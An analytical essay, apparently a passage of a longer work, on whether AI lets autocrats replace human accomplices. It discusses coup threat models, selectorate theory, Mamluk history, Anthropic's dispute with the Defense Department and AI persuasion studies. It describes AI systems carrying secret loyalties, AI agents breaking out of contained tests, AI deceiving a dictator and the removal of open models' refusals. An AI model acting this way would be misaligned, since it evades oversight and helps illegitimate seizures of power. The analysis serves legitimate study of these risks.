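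Even if AI removed the threat of refusal, rulers could still face foreign armies, or rivals with AI of their own. During the transition, soldiers would also have to help install the machines that would replace them, and they could refuse while the ruler still needed them. But they might not recognise that moment, because a general who welcomes robots as a defence against a foreign enemy doesn't necessarily expect one to take his own job.

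### Three ways AI could serve a small group

Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, and each suits a different kind of plotter.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, which would mainly help someone who already holds office, as in a self-coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival country buys robots that its engineers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The head of state need not have planned a takeover by the time the robots arrived.

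Armies would find it hard to prevent a coup carried out with robots. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If robots replaced the operators, preventing a coup would require machines that sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. Armies may understandably not want such machines, since a weapon that wrongly refuses an order could lose a battle. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving human soldiers to deal with any domestic rebellion.

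AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, so even a person with no soldiers, such as the chief executive of an AI company, could attempt a takeover. The executive might replace researchers with obedient AI, then order that AI to put a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next. Some of these systems would eventually run military equipment, and the army's tests might come too late because the loyalty would have originated years before the army bought any of them.

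Researchers have built small demonstrations of models with hidden behaviour. Forethought says the deception in existing models is basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a secret loyalty into a major system would currently take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. The danger depends on whether methods for hiding loyalties improve faster than methods for finding them. Forethought claims only that a company well ahead of its auditors might be able to fool them.

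Finally, a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuading. The group wouldn't need the state to adopt AI widely. It might design and build its own weapons in secret, without human workers who could report it. Forethought expects access to narrow because leading systems are becoming more expensive, governments may centralise their development, and companies may restrict the most dangerous abilities. Restrictions meant to keep powerful AI away from criminals could leave only a few executives and officials with access to it.

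One scenario combines replacing people with coordinating them. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all at once that a coup has broad military support. Private messages are usually a poor way to create common knowledge, but officers who know that everyone consults the same adviser could treat its advice almost like a broadcast, as long as they don't suspect tampering.

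Forethought says all three risk factors require AI much more advanced than that of 2025. AI systems' open or secret loyalties would also matter mainly if governments and armies gave these systems important work. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and cyber-attack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It acknowledges wide disagreement about when, or whether, such AI will arrive, but thinks it plausible enough within five or ten years to justify preparing now. No such AI exists yet, so the argument is little help in judging what a dictator could buy today.

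### What rulers do when they need fewer supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain how a ruler's incentives change with the number of essential supporters. In their selectorate theory, these supporters form the winning coalition, which is drawn from the selectorate, the group of everyone who might become an essential supporter. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be several million party members and the coalition a few hundred of them.

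Rulers can reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everybody, or with private payments. Suppose a ruler can spend $1 billion either on roads worth $2,000 to each citizen or on cash for a coalition of supporters. If the coalition has a million members, the cash would come to only $1,000 each, so they would prefer the roads. If it has a thousand, the cash would come to $1 million each, and the ruler would do better to pay bribes and leave the roads unbuilt.

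Coalition size also affects how much loyalty costs, as a simplified version of the theory shows. Suppose the state has revenue *R*, the selectorate has *S* people and the coalition has *W* people. A challenger offers to divide all the revenue among the next coalition, but supporters who defect can't be sure of being in it. Each has a *W*/*S* chance of a place worth *R*/*W*, so defecting is worth (*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S* on average. The ruler can keep all *W* supporters by paying each slightly more than this, at a total cost of about *R* × *W*/*S*.

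If revenue is $10 billion and the selectorate is a million people, each supporter costs about $10,000. A coalition of 100,000 would cost $1 billion, and a coalition of 1,000 would cost $10 million. A ruler who used AI to shrink the coalition from the larger size to the smaller would save $990 million, and the remaining supporters couldn't demand more because so many people could replace them.

The result changes if AI makes the remaining supporters hard to replace. Suppose only fifty people can run the machines and the ruler needs forty of them. Then *S* is 50 and *W* is 40, so each can demand about $200 million. Keeping forty of them costs $8 billion, far more than keeping 100,000 police officers who are easy to replace. In this version of the theory, AI frees a ruler only if the people who remain are easy to replace or the machines can run without them.

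The winning coalition is also different from the workforce. A ruler may need 100,000 police officers to work but need political support only from their commanders. Replacing the officers with machines might leave the coalition the same size, or shift influence from police chiefs to whoever controls the software. The theory's statistical support is also in dispute. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-examined the original tests and found that most of the effects of coalition size disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The theory is more useful for thinking through incentives than for predicting how a particular country would change.

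At the extreme, a ruler would need no supporters and so, according to selectorate theory, would have no political reason to provide anything for anyone. There might still be an economic reason, since healthy and educated people pay more tax, but this too would weaken if machines produced most of the revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The ruler could still choose to be generous, but nobody could force them to be.

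### How much would a ruler have to automate?

Suppose a crackdown needs the work of 100,000 people and only 30,000 would obey the order. Without machines, the ruler is 70,000 people short and the crackdown fails. If machines can do 70% of the work, the 30,000 can do the rest. The ruler doesn't need to automate the jobs of people who would have obeyed anyway.

The share of the work that machines must supply is one minus the ratio of willing people to people needed. This share is the same whether robots take over whole jobs or better tools let each willing person do the work of 3.3 people. The table varies the invented numbers but assumes throughout that the crackdown needs 100,000 people's work.

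| People who would obey | Work that only people can do | Share machines must supply | Result if machines do all they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | None | 20% | Succeeds |
| 30,000 | None | 70% | Succeeds |
| 5,000 | None | 95% | Succeeds |
| 30,000 | 25,000 people's work | 70% | Succeeds, with 5,000 people to spare |
| 30,000 | 40,000 people's work | 70%, but they can supply only 60% | Fails, 10,000 people short |

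A popular ruler who is slightly short of police might need machines for a fifth of the work, while a hated one would need them for nearly all of it. Both still need enough willing people to do the jobs machines can't. If those jobs take 40,000 people, a ruler with 30,000 willing people fails even if machines do everything else perfectly.

Machines also create work. Suppose every ten jobs they take over require one extra technician. The ruler would then have to automate about 78,000 jobs, instead of 70,000, to get by with 30,000 people. If machines can do only 75,000 of the original jobs, the ruler needs people for the other 25,000, plus 7,500 technicians. That is 2,500 more people than the ruler has, so a crackdown that succeeded in the table now fails.

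The reasoning so far wrongly assumes that willing people are interchangeable. If a crackdown needs 2,000 pilots and only 500 will fly, 29,500 loyal clerks can't replace the missing pilots. But the ruler can also benefit when people are willing to do some jobs and not others. Most people might agree to drive lorries or guard warehouses during a crackdown, and refuse only to shoot or arrest people. Berkowitz's electrician would be one of those still willing to help. If shooting and arresting made up 15,000 of the 100,000 jobs, machines that did just those jobs might be enough, even though they did only 15% of the work.

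The number of willing people isn't fixed either, because soldiers consider what others will do before deciding whether to obey. Suppose machines can do only half the work, so that the ruler with 30,000 willing people is still 20,000 short. If the machines make the crackdown look likely to succeed, another 20,000 people may decide that refusing is pointless and dangerous. Forethought notes that coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A partly automated army could likewise discourage the remaining soldiers from resisting. But if the machines failed early, some of the 30,000 might also refuse, since some had probably agreed to obey only because they expected to win.

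## The case that an autocrat with AI still depends on other people

A ruler who replaces 70,000 police officers with machines no longer needs those officers to obey, but still needs people to build, power and repair the machines, and those people can refuse too. Those who hold the third view of AI and takeover can accept that machines may do much of the repression, but they deny that the ruler would then depend on nobody. Some of them think the new dependence could be more dangerous than the old one.

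### The new accomplices

Developers train the AI models and fix their faults. Operators run the models and control who can give them instructions. Other people supply chips and electricity, and maintenance crews look after the data centres, cameras and robots. The table's numbers are rough guesses, and the last column matters more.

| Accomplices | Rough number | What happens if they stop work |
|---|---|---|
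| Model developers | A few hundred to a few thousand for a leading model | Existing models keep running, but nobody improves or repairs them |
| Operators | Perhaps a few dozen for one system | The system could stop within minutes |
| Chip makers | Tens of thousands, mostly abroad | Existing chips keep working for years |
| Power workers | Thousands | Data centres stop when their backup fuel runs out |
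| Maintenance crews | More as the number of machines grows | Machines fail one by one |

Chip makers have power over an autocrat who needs AI, but it works slowly. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A dictator in another country can't order either of them to do anything. If they refused to sell to him, though, the chips he already had would keep working, and he might be able to smuggle in more, as smugglers have got banned chips into China. A refusal would therefore do little to stop a coup that took only a few days.

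Power workers could stop a data centre much faster, but they may not know what the power is used for, since the same grid supplies hospitals and surveillance centres. Operators are the most likely to both understand an order and be able to block it immediately.

This is less of a worry for a ruler if someone else can do an operator's job. Suppose a system has twenty operators, and each has a 5% chance of refusing an order to help with a crackdown. If one refusal is enough to stop the system, the chance that it stops is 64%. If the others can cover for two missing colleagues, so that it takes three refusals, the chance falls to about 8%. These figures assume that the operators decide independently. In practice, one refusal might encourage others, or the arrest of the first person to refuse might frighten the rest. A ruler would therefore gain more from training spare operators than from cutting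 the number of operators from twenty to fifteen.

Twenty people are also much easier to watch and pay than 100,000 police officers. The ruler could make them all rich, house them in a guarded compound and know where their families live. The argument that dependence just moves elsewhere is weakest here, because it may move to people whom the ruler can control more easily.

New accomplices can help a ruler against old ones. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire describes how Xi Jinping has centralised control of China's AI sector. The state promotes firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs, and one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. Executives who owe their success to the leader could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with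 the established elite. Kaire thinks no one yet knows how far this will go.

Suppliers can also gain power over the state. *Algorithmic A-Legality* gives the example of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Palantir's chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the US government's central operating system. The article argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control in this way. That claim seems too strong when the supplier is a local company, because a dictator can arrest its executives. It is more plausible when a small dictatorship rents its AI from a company in a powerful foreign country.

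### Why able subordinates are more dangerous

Rulers need some of their remaining accomplices to be very good at their jobs. Egorov and Sonin use a simple model to show why this is a problem. A dictator faces a challenge, such as a coup or a mass protest, and relies on a minister to judge how serious it is. A weak challenge always fails, while a strong one succeeds only if the minister changes sides.

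The minister always recognises a strong challenge. The minister recognises a weak one with probability λ, which measures competence, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. A minister who joins the rebels collects a bribe if they win and suffers a punishment worth *c* if they lose. The dictator can't threaten to punish a successful traitor, because the dictator will have lost power by then.

Let *q* be the chance that a challenge is weak. A minister who believes it is strong will betray the dictator for any bribe larger than *c*(1 − λ) × *q*/(1 − *q*). If weak and strong challenges are equally common, the threshold is *c*(1 − λ). A less able minister who recognises only a fifth of weak challenges would want a bribe of at least 0.8*c*, while one who recognises nine in ten would accept 0.1*c*. The abler minister accepts a smaller bribe only because the risk of joining the losing side by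 mistake is smaller.

A nervous dictator therefore has a reason to appoint mediocre people, and then hears less about what is going on. Egorov and Sonin mention Nicolae Ceaușescu, who called a mass rally in Romania in December 1989 to show how much support he had. The crowd's anger visibly surprised him.

They also cite research on China that finds the same trade-off between loyalty and competence. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that when the regime worried more about domestic threats than foreign ones, it favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. But Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim argue that since Mao the Communist Party has avoided this problem by rotating and promoting officials within the party,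 so a well-organised regime may be able to manage the trade-off.

A ruler who relied on AI instead of a minister to judge threats would still have to choose between loyalty and competence when hiring an engineer to check it. If the program worked, the ruler would gain a lot, because it could judge threats better than any minister and nobody could bribe it. But someone would still have to check that it was working and that no one had tampered with it. A loyal but incompetent person couldn't do this, and an engineer good enough to find tampering would also be good enough to tamper with the program.

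A ruler could have several teams check one another, much as dictators set up rival secret services. That would make betrayal harder but require more accomplices.

### Guards strong enough to remove the ruler

Armies create a similar problem, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to stage a coup, and weakening it to prevent one may leave it useless against an enemy. Scholars usually conclude that the risk of a coup is greatest when a serious threat forces the ruler to build up the army.

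McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning is flawed. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies, who may be foreign armies or rebels at home. If those enemies are dangerous enough, taking power isn't worth it.

In the model, an army of strength *m* beats an opponent of strength *n* with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*) if both sides are equally competent. Suppose the army has strength 3 and the ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds three quarters of the time. Suppose also that the general values ruling the country at 1, keeping his present position at 0.5, and death or prison at 0, and that attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1.

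If the outside enemy has strength 1, the army defeats it three quarters of the time. Staying loyal is worth 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, to the general. A coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.46, so he rebels. If the enemy has strength 9, the army defeats it a quarter of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup about 0.09, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knew the size of the threat could always keep the general loyal with some mix of rewards and restrictions, though this would sometimes make the army less effective. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler prepares for a small threat, the army will be loyal but will lose if the threat is large. A ruler who prepares for a large threat still holds back some resources for fear of a coup, which leaves the army weaker than it should be but strong enough to rebel if the threat turns out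 to be small.

McMahon and Slantchev also dispute Egorov and Sonin's explanation of why dictators hire mediocre people. They argue that a competent officer costs no more than an incompetent one, while weapons are expensive, so a frightened ruler should appoint good officers and give them smaller budgets. They also find it odd that the model defines competence as the ability to judge an enemy, separate from any ability to defeat it. This is a fair criticism when the model is applied to generals, but it has less force for people who run surveillance systems, since judging threats is most of their job.

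An army can also betray a ruler by declining to fight off an uprising. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, more than for the risk of a coup. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the old one.

Many of the people an autocrat needs to run AI are in the same position. A secret policeman who has tortured people has good reason to fear a new government, but a data-centre engineer would be useful to almost any government. A ruler who replaces the policeman with the engineer may get someone who is less likely to object to the work, as Roger Berkowitz suggested about electricians, but who also has less to lose if the regime falls.

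An autocrat with robot soldiers would still face the guardianship dilemma, because somebody would command the robots and might want to rule, even though the robots wouldn't. A general planning a coup today has to persuade colonels, who have to persuade their troops, and any of them might refuse or inform the ruler. A general in command of obedient robots wouldn't need to persuade them. In the example with the strong enemy, if the cost of attempting a coup fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a coup would be worth about 0.17 and loyalty still 0.125, so the general who had stayed loyal would now rebel.

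Human soldiers can refuse orders, which protects citizens from a ruler and also protects the ruler from disloyal generals. A ruler with a robot army could try to keep sole command of it. That might work for a few hundred palace guards, but nobody can personally direct an army spread over a large country, and the ruler would have reason to fear each commander given authority over the robots.

### The Mamluks

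Long before robots existed, rulers tried to stop depending on their subjects by buying soldiers. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled a large empire from Iraq, built up a guard of Turkic slave soldiers in the ninth century. In 861, some of the guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Over the following nine years, soldiers deposed or killed three of the next four caliphs.

The idea spread through the Islamic world anyway, and its best-known result was in Egypt. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) describes the system. Dealers bought boys abroad and took them to Egypt for military training. These soldiers, the mamluks, kept their Turkic names and language and had no relatives among the Egyptians. They couldn't pass their status on to their sons, so the army had to keep importing new recruits. This isolation was meant to leave a soldier with nobody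 to be loyal to except his master and his comrades.

The comrades turned out to matter more. In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of mamluks, the slave soldiers in Hume's remark about the sultan of Egypt. He died in 1249, and the next year his mamluks killed his son and heir and took Egypt for themselves.

Mamluks who became sultan faced the same problem. In 1260 Sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army in Palestine, and other mamluks murdered him on the way home. The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a general is most tempted to rebel once a serious enemy no longer looks dangerous, although personal rivalries probably contributed as much to the murder.

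Later commanders often preferred to rule through someone else. Between 1341 and 1382 they put twelve descendants of Sultan al-Nasir Muhammad on the throne, who reigned for an average of about three and a half years each. Historians generally regard these sultans as puppets and usually say they were easy to depose because they were young, as Bauden notes in *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets* (2009).

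The Mamluk Sultanate lasted from 1250 to 1517 and was one of the great powers of its time. Its army as a body was secure, even under a vulnerable sultan. A state can therefore rely on bought soldiers without falling apart.

Blaydes traces the eventual decline to the soldiers' own interests. The state paid mamluks with temporary grants of farmland, which their children couldn't inherit. Wealthy people learned to shelter land from the state by putting it into religious endowments. Comparing land surveys from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries, she finds that the share of farmland set aside for soldiers fell while the share in endowments rose. That left less money for defence, and in 1517 the Ottomans conquered Egypt. The soldiers had been chosen because they had no local ties, but they acquired families and property and began to look after them. An autocrat who replaced soldiers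 with robots would still depend on engineers and commanders with children to provide for.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns in the two regions were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later stayed in power longer than Muslim sultans. European kings depended on local lords for soldiers, so the lords could bargain with them and limit what they did. Sultans with imported armies needed local notables much less. Blaydes and Chaney argue that the limits on European kings made their rule more stable.

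If they are right, a ruler who becomes less dependent on subjects may end up less secure. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two regions differed in many other ways, including in how power was passed on. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European monarchies were more stable when the crown passed to the eldest son, since everyone knew who would rule next. The Mamluks had no settled rule of succession.

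There are also counter-examples. On 10 August 1792 hundreds of Swiss soldiers died defending the palace of Louis XVI of France, long after many French troops had stopped obeying him. The Janissaries, an Ottoman infantry corps that had begun as slave soldiers, killed a sultan in 1622. In 1826 one of his successors, Mahmud II, destroyed the corps using artillery and gunners who were willing to fire it.

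The history of the Mamluks is strong evidence that isolating armed people from society doesn't make them obedient. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the Mamluks wanted power and wealth for themselves. If machines didn't want these things, the lesson would apply only to the people who controlled them.

### When the machine is the problem

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI could end up controlling a dictator. In *Nexus* (2024), he imagines a surveillance system waking a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asking for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator always believes such warnings, the system decides who lives and who holds office, but if he ignores a true one, he dies. Harari argues that AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy because it would have to manipulate only one person.

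He compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of the information he received. But Tiberius had Sejanus executed in the year 31, reportedly after the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia got a warning past Sejanus. A modern dictator could likewise keep a few trusted people who reported to him directly. They would protect him from being deceived by his AI, but he would then depend on them.

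Harari's scenario needs an AI with its own aims, or a person secretly directing it, but ordinary error could do similar damage. A system that mistakenly accused loyal generals of treason might lead the ruler to arrest them and give the remaining generals a good reason to plot.

A ruler who gave AI agents weapons or access to the state's computers would want people to supervise them, and would then depend on those people. AI companies already have some trouble keeping their systems within limits. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests that should have stayed contained.

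Some developers want their models to refuse to help with a takeover. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

An AI model's refusal could be a stronger check than human refusal. Soldiers find it hard to refuse together because each fears being the only one, but a thousand copies of one model would probably respond to the same order in the same way. This uniformity is also a danger, because if the model complied with an order it should refuse, all thousand copies would help.

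A takeover may also be hard to recognise, because plotters could divide the work into dull tasks, such as merging address lists or planning lorry routes, none of which would look like part of a coup. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist legitimate human correction through deception or sabotage. There are good safety reasons for that, but it means Claude's refusal to help lasts only as long as the people who control its training want it to.

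### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

An AI company can refuse a government's demands, just as its model can. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. The department later insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't reject such weapons in principle, but said current AI wasn't reliable enough for them.

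Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, and the company refused. On the day of the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government had previously used such measures against firms with links to foreign adversaries.

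Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected, so the two companies' protections differed. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

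Anthropic's refusal made a private contract dispute public, and probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign without stating any limits. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The six-month phase-out suggests that the armed forces couldn't replace Claude immediately. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

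The department still had AI after the refusal. If four suppliers each had a 70% chance of refusing an order, and decided independently, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. Similarly, in 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. Google let its contract expire, and other companies carried on the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

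Nobody was attempting a takeover in the Anthropic dispute, and the company could rely on courts, newspapers and other customers. A supplier that refused an established dictator would have much less protection. The dispute is a more encouraging guide to the early stages of a self-coup, when courts still function and a delay of a few months might matter.

### How a ruler could get round the suppliers

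A government that can't persuade a company can sometimes take control of it. During the dispute, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry. He didn't carry out the threat, but a ruler who no longer had to worry about the courts could go much further.

Taking over a company doesn't guarantee that its engineers will keep working, but rulers have forced skilled people to work before. Stalin's secret police ran prison laboratories for scientists and engineers. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, designed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner, and it served in the Second World War. Engineers today might be able to resist more subtly than Tupolev could. If he had designed a bomber that couldn't fly, the first test would have exposed him, but an instruction hidden in an AI system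 might stay unnoticed until someone used it.

A ruler could also avoid depending on the developer by using an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company that made it can't switch it off, and the model's refusals are fairly easy to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of thirteen open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a request. When they suppressed that pattern, the models complied with harmful requests they would normally have refused.

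Open models are a serious weakness in any plan that relies on models to refuse. They have tended to be less capable than the best closed models, but a secret police force sorting through private messages may not need the best. It would still need chips, electricity and a few competent people to run the system.

AI may also reduce the number of engineers a ruler needs. Companies already use AI to write much of their software, including the software for developing new AI. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, so a ruler in 2026 couldn't dismiss the engineers and expect progress to continue. If AI could do the whole job, a ruler would no longer need a few thousand engineers, and those who remained would lose bargaining power because AI could replace them too.

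That would remove much of the dependence described so far, at least within the country. It would also make the machines harder to check. If AI both designed and tested each new system, the ruler would have to rely on AI to confirm that the system still obeyed. The ruler could keep a few engineers to check, but they would have to be very good, and judging by Egorov and Sonin's model, the best engineers would probably be the cheapest to bribe.

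## Whether AI persuades more people than broadcasting does

A ruler who can't replace enough accomplices with machines might instead use AI to persuade more people to help. Rulers can already do this with radio and television, so the added risk from AI persuasion depends on how many more people it would convince.

### The persuasion rate

A message can look weak because few people heard it, or because most of those who heard it already agreed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, allow for both with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it. Researchers calculate it by comparing a group that got the message with a similar group that mostly didn't. If *d* is the difference between the groups in the share of people who act, *e* the difference in the share who received the message, and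 *b* the share who would have acted without it, then the persuasion rate is

*f* = *d* / (*e* × (1 − *b*)).

A small rise in turnout can reflect a high rate of persuasion. Suppose a campaign mails cards urging people to vote, and turnout rises by one percentage point. If only 10% of people received a card and 80% would have voted anyway, the cards persuaded 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, of the recipients who would otherwise have stayed at home.

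The rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow collected from real campaigns and news media are mostly much lower.

| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Voted Republican | 11.6% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Voted against the government | 10.2% |
| Free copies of *The Washington Post*, 2005 | Said they voted Democratic | 20.0% |
| Canvassers at the door | Turned out to vote | 11.8% and 15.6% |
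| Personal phone calls | Turned out to vote | 4.5% and 20.5% |
| Cards in the post | Turned out to vote | 1.0% |

Getting supporters to the polls is easier than getting opponents to change sides. Researchers pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that mail, calls and visits had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Television advertising can have a larger effect for a short time. A candidate for governor of Texas let political scientists randomly choose where his advertisements ran first. The advertisements clearly improved voters' opinion of him, but most of the gain vanished within about a week.

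The most useful case for thinking about dictators is Russia in 1999, when NTV was the only major network that did not back the government's party. The opposition did better where people could receive NTV, and the effect was largest among people who knew little about politics and had few other sources of news. That one dissenting channel could reduce the government's vote helps to explain why Montesinos spent so much on Peru's television owners.

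### Conversations with AI

In most experiments on AI persuasion, volunteers rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how much conversations with 19 AI models changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked to one of the models, GPT-4o.

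Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive, a 41% advantage, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on conversation, and a newspaper or broadcaster could have delivered the same message.

Personalisation made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's own explanation of their views, and trained others on details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added as much as one point. The result suggests that fitting each argument to its reader would do little to overcome the limits of propaganda. It doesn't rule out benefits from cruder targeting, in which a regime only chooses who hears a message. Such targeting might have helped Nazi radio.

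Views of politicians can be harder to shift than views of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025 moved opposing voters by around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years, so their views were probably harder to change. It would be similarly hard to change people's views of a ruler who has been in power for a decade.

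### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

These results show that AI can persuade people, but not whether it does so better than a person would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 past conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

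| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, strongly predicted how persuasive it was.

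The AI beat debaters who had to type, largely by saying more. A radio announcer could say as much in the same time. At 294 words a reply, an AI produces about 1,900 words in a typical conversation of six or seven replies. An announcer speaking at 150 words a minute would need about thirteen minutes to say that much, and the median conversation in the contest lasted fourteen. Radio can't reply to each person's doubts as AI can, but broadcasters have been able to deliver that much argument for a century.

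Political advertising is a closer comparison to broadcasting. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots against real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents rose by 13.5 percentage points with the video and 20.3 with the chatbots. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by almost 14 points, against about 6 for a video in an earlier study. People spent several minutes with the chatbots, so the longer exposure may explain part of the difference.

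In a second experiment, with newer models, every participant initially disagreed with the chatbot. Hardly any would have switched sides without the conversation, so the results give an estimate of the persuasion rate. The models persuaded at least 17 to 26% of opponents when arguing for the liberal position, and at least 8 to 12% when arguing for the conservative one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's figures for partisan news are similar, but they measure votes, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for participants' opinions immediately after the chat.

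Most of the change in opinion faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points.

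### The price of a persuaded voter

Campaigns also have to pay for people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that persuading one American voter costs $100 with advertisements and between $48 and $74 with a chatbot. The chatbots used older models and were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In one experiment, support for an immigration policy was still about 5 points higher five weeks after people talked to the chatbot or watched the video.

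Showing a video once on YouTube cost about 5 cents during the 2024 campaign. Real viewers pay less attention than survey volunteers, so the researchers asked twelve experts how much of the effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. This reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

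To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only 5 cents went to running the AI. They assumed that these conversations would persuade people at the same rate as in the survey, one in 20, so each persuaded voter cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Recruiting people through a paid survey site instead lowered this to $48.

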